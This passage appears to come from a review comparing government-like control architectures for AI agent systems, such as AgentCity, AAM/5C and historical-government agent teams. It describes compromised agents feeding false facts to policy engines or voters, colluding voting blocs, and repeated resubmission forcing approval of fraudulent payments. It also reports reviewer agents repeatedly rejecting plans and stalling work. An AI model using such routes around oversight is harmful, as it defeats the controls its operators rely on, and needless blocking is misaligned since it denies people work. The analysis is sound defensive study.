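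If the judges fail to act, the automatic freezes still work. But Ruan and Zhang concede that the design has no defence against an attacker who controls the judges and most of the agents. They also treat four "clerk" agents as trustworthy and leave them out of the threat analysis. These clerks register members, run the debates, brief the voters on the evidence and turn decisions into contracts. Software limits the clerk who writes the contract by checking that it matches the approved proposal, but a compromised briefing clerk could give every voter the same false evidence.

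As of their April 2026 paper, Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. They had planned 40 main runs with 200 agents each, but had no results from them. Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents would join, and five of them would vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, the easiest kind of collusion to detect. Fixed rules would replace the human judges. Even a good result would therefore be weak evidence of how the design would work against careful colluders or with real judges.

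### AAM/5C and its two signatures

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design called AAM/5C for a single large organisation. A payment to Norwood would pass through four components:

1. A language model proposes the payment.
2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, compares the proposal with signed rules and accepts or refuses it.
3. A third component issues a single-use token for the accepted payment. It can withhold a token, but it cannot issue one without the engine's approval.
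4. A checkpoint in front of the bank connection verifies the token, writes a log entry and lets the payment through.

The first, second and fourth steps resemble gates that other researchers have built. The process for changing the rules is more distinctive. One person drafts a change, and two others must sign it if it would permit more, for example by raising a payment limit. Either of those two can tighten a rule alone, with immediate effect. Goujon reasons that refusing more actions creates no new security risk. However, an attacker who takes over one of these two accounts could stop the company from paying anyone.

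The two signatures protect the rules but not the facts the engine applies them to. Suppose a rule allows payment only after delivery, and a compromised agent falsely reports to the engine that Norwood's goods have arrived. The engine applies the rule correctly and approves the payment. Goujon acknowledges that falsified context produces a "deterministic and false verdict". The proposed fix is to require every decisive fact to come from a component other than the agent under review. Here, the warehouse system could confirm the delivery.

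That moves the trust to the warehouse system, and the policy engine remains a weak point. Goujon concedes that whoever compromises the agent running the engine can widen what the system permits without help from the other branches. The token issuer also supplies some of the engine's facts, such as whether an agent is in quarantine, so it could distort a verdict even though it cannot make one. The three powers are therefore less independent than they would appear in a diagram.

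Goujon says in the book that the design is untested. The design guarantees by construction that every action that passes the checkpoint has an authorisation and a log entry, provided that certain assumptions hold, including that the checkpoint works correctly and nobody has stolen the signing keys. Future pilots would need to test whether an agent can get around the checkpoint. Goujon also lists two threats against which none of the main technical defences is strong: an insider who signs a malicious rule, and a compromised model supplier.

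### Seven historical governments as agent systems

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) ran the only direct comparison in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*. They built teams of agents based on seven historical governments and compared them with a single agent, using three models. They used two benchmarks, PinchBench, which has 23 fairly short tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email, and ClaweBench, which has 104 longer ones.

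The designs differ mainly in how work moves between agents. In the Qin-Han, Mongol and Soviet systems, each agent passes its work to the next. The Tang system adds a reviewer that can send a plan back for revision. The US system has five reviewers, and a rejection by any of them ends the task. In the Edo system, four agents work in parallel. In the Athenian system, seven agents vote on a proposal. The table gives the percentage scores, with the average of the six in the last column.

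| System | PinchBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ClaweBench: MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin-Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 | 50.9 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 | 49.1 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 | 48.5 |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 | 43.3 |
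| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 | 42.2 |
| Athenian | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 | 41.2 |
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 | 38.2 |
| US federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 | 35.4 |

The ranking depends heavily on the model. On PinchBench, the Tang system came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. The gap between the best and worst systems was 57 to 61 percentage points on PinchBench, but only 8 to 12 on ClaweBench. The 57-point gap was between the Tang system and the single agent, both running on MiniMax. Among the seven governments alone, the gap with MiniMax was 45 points.

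Only the Qin-Han system beat the single agent in all six comparisons. It has no reviewer with a veto, but an observer watches each step and can intervene. The US system, which has the most checks, beat the single agent in two of the six.

Reviewers could greatly increase token use. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks hit the limit of 32 steps without an approval. The system used about 89,000 tokens per task and scored about the same as a single agent, which used 4,000. The US system avoided such loops by ending a task at the first rejection, but with MiniMax it scored zero on 12 of 23 tasks. With the same model, the Edo system scored almost twice as high and used 48,000 tokens per task, compared with 123,000 for the US system.

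Fei and colleagues included no attacks, so the scores measure how well each team works, not how well it resists compromise. A reviewer that blocks useful work might also block fraud. The differences are also hard to attribute to structure alone, because the teams varied in size and each agent had instructions written to suit its historical role. Each combination seems to have been run only once, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

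The software has an optional feature that would shorten the Tang system's loops by forcing an approval after a set number of rejections. This is sensible for drafting emails but dangerous for payments, because a fraudster could get an invoice approved just by resubmitting it enough times.

### What the institution guarantees and what the model contributes

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested which kinds of reliability come from the rules around the agents and which come from the agents themselves. They built a simulated mining settlement where agents haul ore, draw water and perform other duties. Software checks every attempted action against the true state of the simulated world, then either adds the action to a permanent record or refuses it with a reason. The original agents followed fixed programs and did not use a language model.

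The researchers then damaged, restarted, replaced or deceived the agents while the rules stayed the same.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their behaviour | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the filter on what they remember | Accepted actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per simulated week | Stayed valid |
| Killed them in the middle of a task | They lost their private memory | They recovered their duties from it and duplicated no work |
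| Replaced them with a language model | They retried a blocked action one to three times instead of about 41 | No duplicated work |
| Told them about a load of ore that did not exist | Those that believed it made about 900 futile attempts per run | The software refused all 5,455 attempts |

The agents determined how much useful work got done and how much effort they wasted, while the software determined what counted as done. Agents set to distrust the source of the false story made no futile attempts, so good judgement saved a lot of effort even though the record was safe without it.

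Marsden and colleagues barely tested the software's guarantee to reject false claims that a duty was complete, because all 2,581 claims from the language model were true. They also did not test a capable agent looking for a way around the rules, which is what a company would worry about most.

The software could reject every false attempt partly because it had access to the true state of the world. A company's payment software has to rely on records that someone may have falsified.

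Another part of the study shows how much a court depends on its evidence. When a mine face collapsed, a tribunal, also ordinary software, had to decide whether sabotage was the cause. At first it could not tell a sudden warning sign from a long-standing one, and it often failed to look closely for tool marks. A new rule required each warning to include the previous reading. This cut false accusations from 44 to 4 out of 107 verdicts, while the agents and the tribunal's independence stayed the same.

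More evidence did not always improve the tribunal's verdicts. When the tool marks were unreadable, the tribunal blamed innocent agents in 60 of 102 verdicts if it could consult the agents' beliefs. Without access to those beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained. Adding a truthful eyewitness made this access only partly useful. In a larger set of 107 verdicts, again with unreadable marks, the eyewitness raised the number of correct verdicts from 0 to 16 and reduced the number blaming innocent agents from 65 to 55. AgentCity's human judges would face a similar problem because they would have to work from logs of the agents' actions and votes.

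### Is the analogy worth its cost?

The settlement is much closer to a gate with a reliable record than to a government with three branches, so its results support the simpler design. Jing's four-role design is also simpler, and with a sandbox it stopped most attempts to bypass its gate. Neither AgentCity nor AAM/5C has been tested this way.

The government-like designs add two things that a gate and a reviewer lack. One is protection for the rules themselves, which Goujon's two signatures provide. But a company can require two signatures for changes to an ordinary gate without adopting the other layers. Goujon largely accepts this point, agreeing "in part" with the objection that AAM/5C is just an established security architecture applied to agents, and claiming only some additions as new, such as the signed link between a verdict and its token.

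The other addition is a court that can punish misconduct afterwards. It may deter owners who have a deposit to lose, but cannot recall a payment that has already left the bank. It also gives little protection inside one company if the same operator appoints the legislature, the executive and the judges.

Ruan and Zhang's best reply is that a gate needs an owner, and no single company can impose one on agents from many companies trading on the open internet. They therefore need a shared way to make rules and resolve disputes. This is a good reason to study AgentCity for such markets, though banks and ordinary contracts already provide some of this. The argument doesn't justify building a legislature for agents that one company controls, such as those that handle its invoices.

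The costs are easier to see than the benefits, although most of the figures are the designers' own projections:

- **Delay.** Goujon allows half a second for each authorisation and admits that this is too slow for some uses, such as factory control, where the target is 50 milliseconds. There, agents would act under permits issued in advance, which means fewer fresh checks.
- **Deadlock.** Goujon describes how one component could request more servers, another could isolate the new servers as intruders, and the first could request more until the budget rule refused and the work stopped. The proposed remedy is to reverse a decision only when the expected improvement is large enough, but nobody has tested it on these agents.
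- **Money and staff.** Goujon's example company would spend about €450,000 a year on the system, 60% of it on people. Projected savings are 2.8 times the cost in the central scenario but less than the cost in the cautious one. AgentCity's default settings would bring in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so humans would have to adjust them.
- **Extra targets.** AgentCity adds clerks, voters and judges, and AAM/5C adds a token issuer and several signing keys. An extra component helps only if an attacker has to compromise it as well as the others, which is not true of AAM/5C's policy engine.

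Goujon replies that smaller organisations can combine roles, so two full-time salaries might cover all five human roles. They still need three people, because the person who drafts a rule may not sign it and the two signatures must come from different people. To address delay and deadlock, Fei and colleagues instead suggest letting the system switch between forms of government as tasks change. In a system that handles money, this would create a new and very powerful role. Whoever controls the switch could choose a structure with no reviewer, so switching would also need two signatures.
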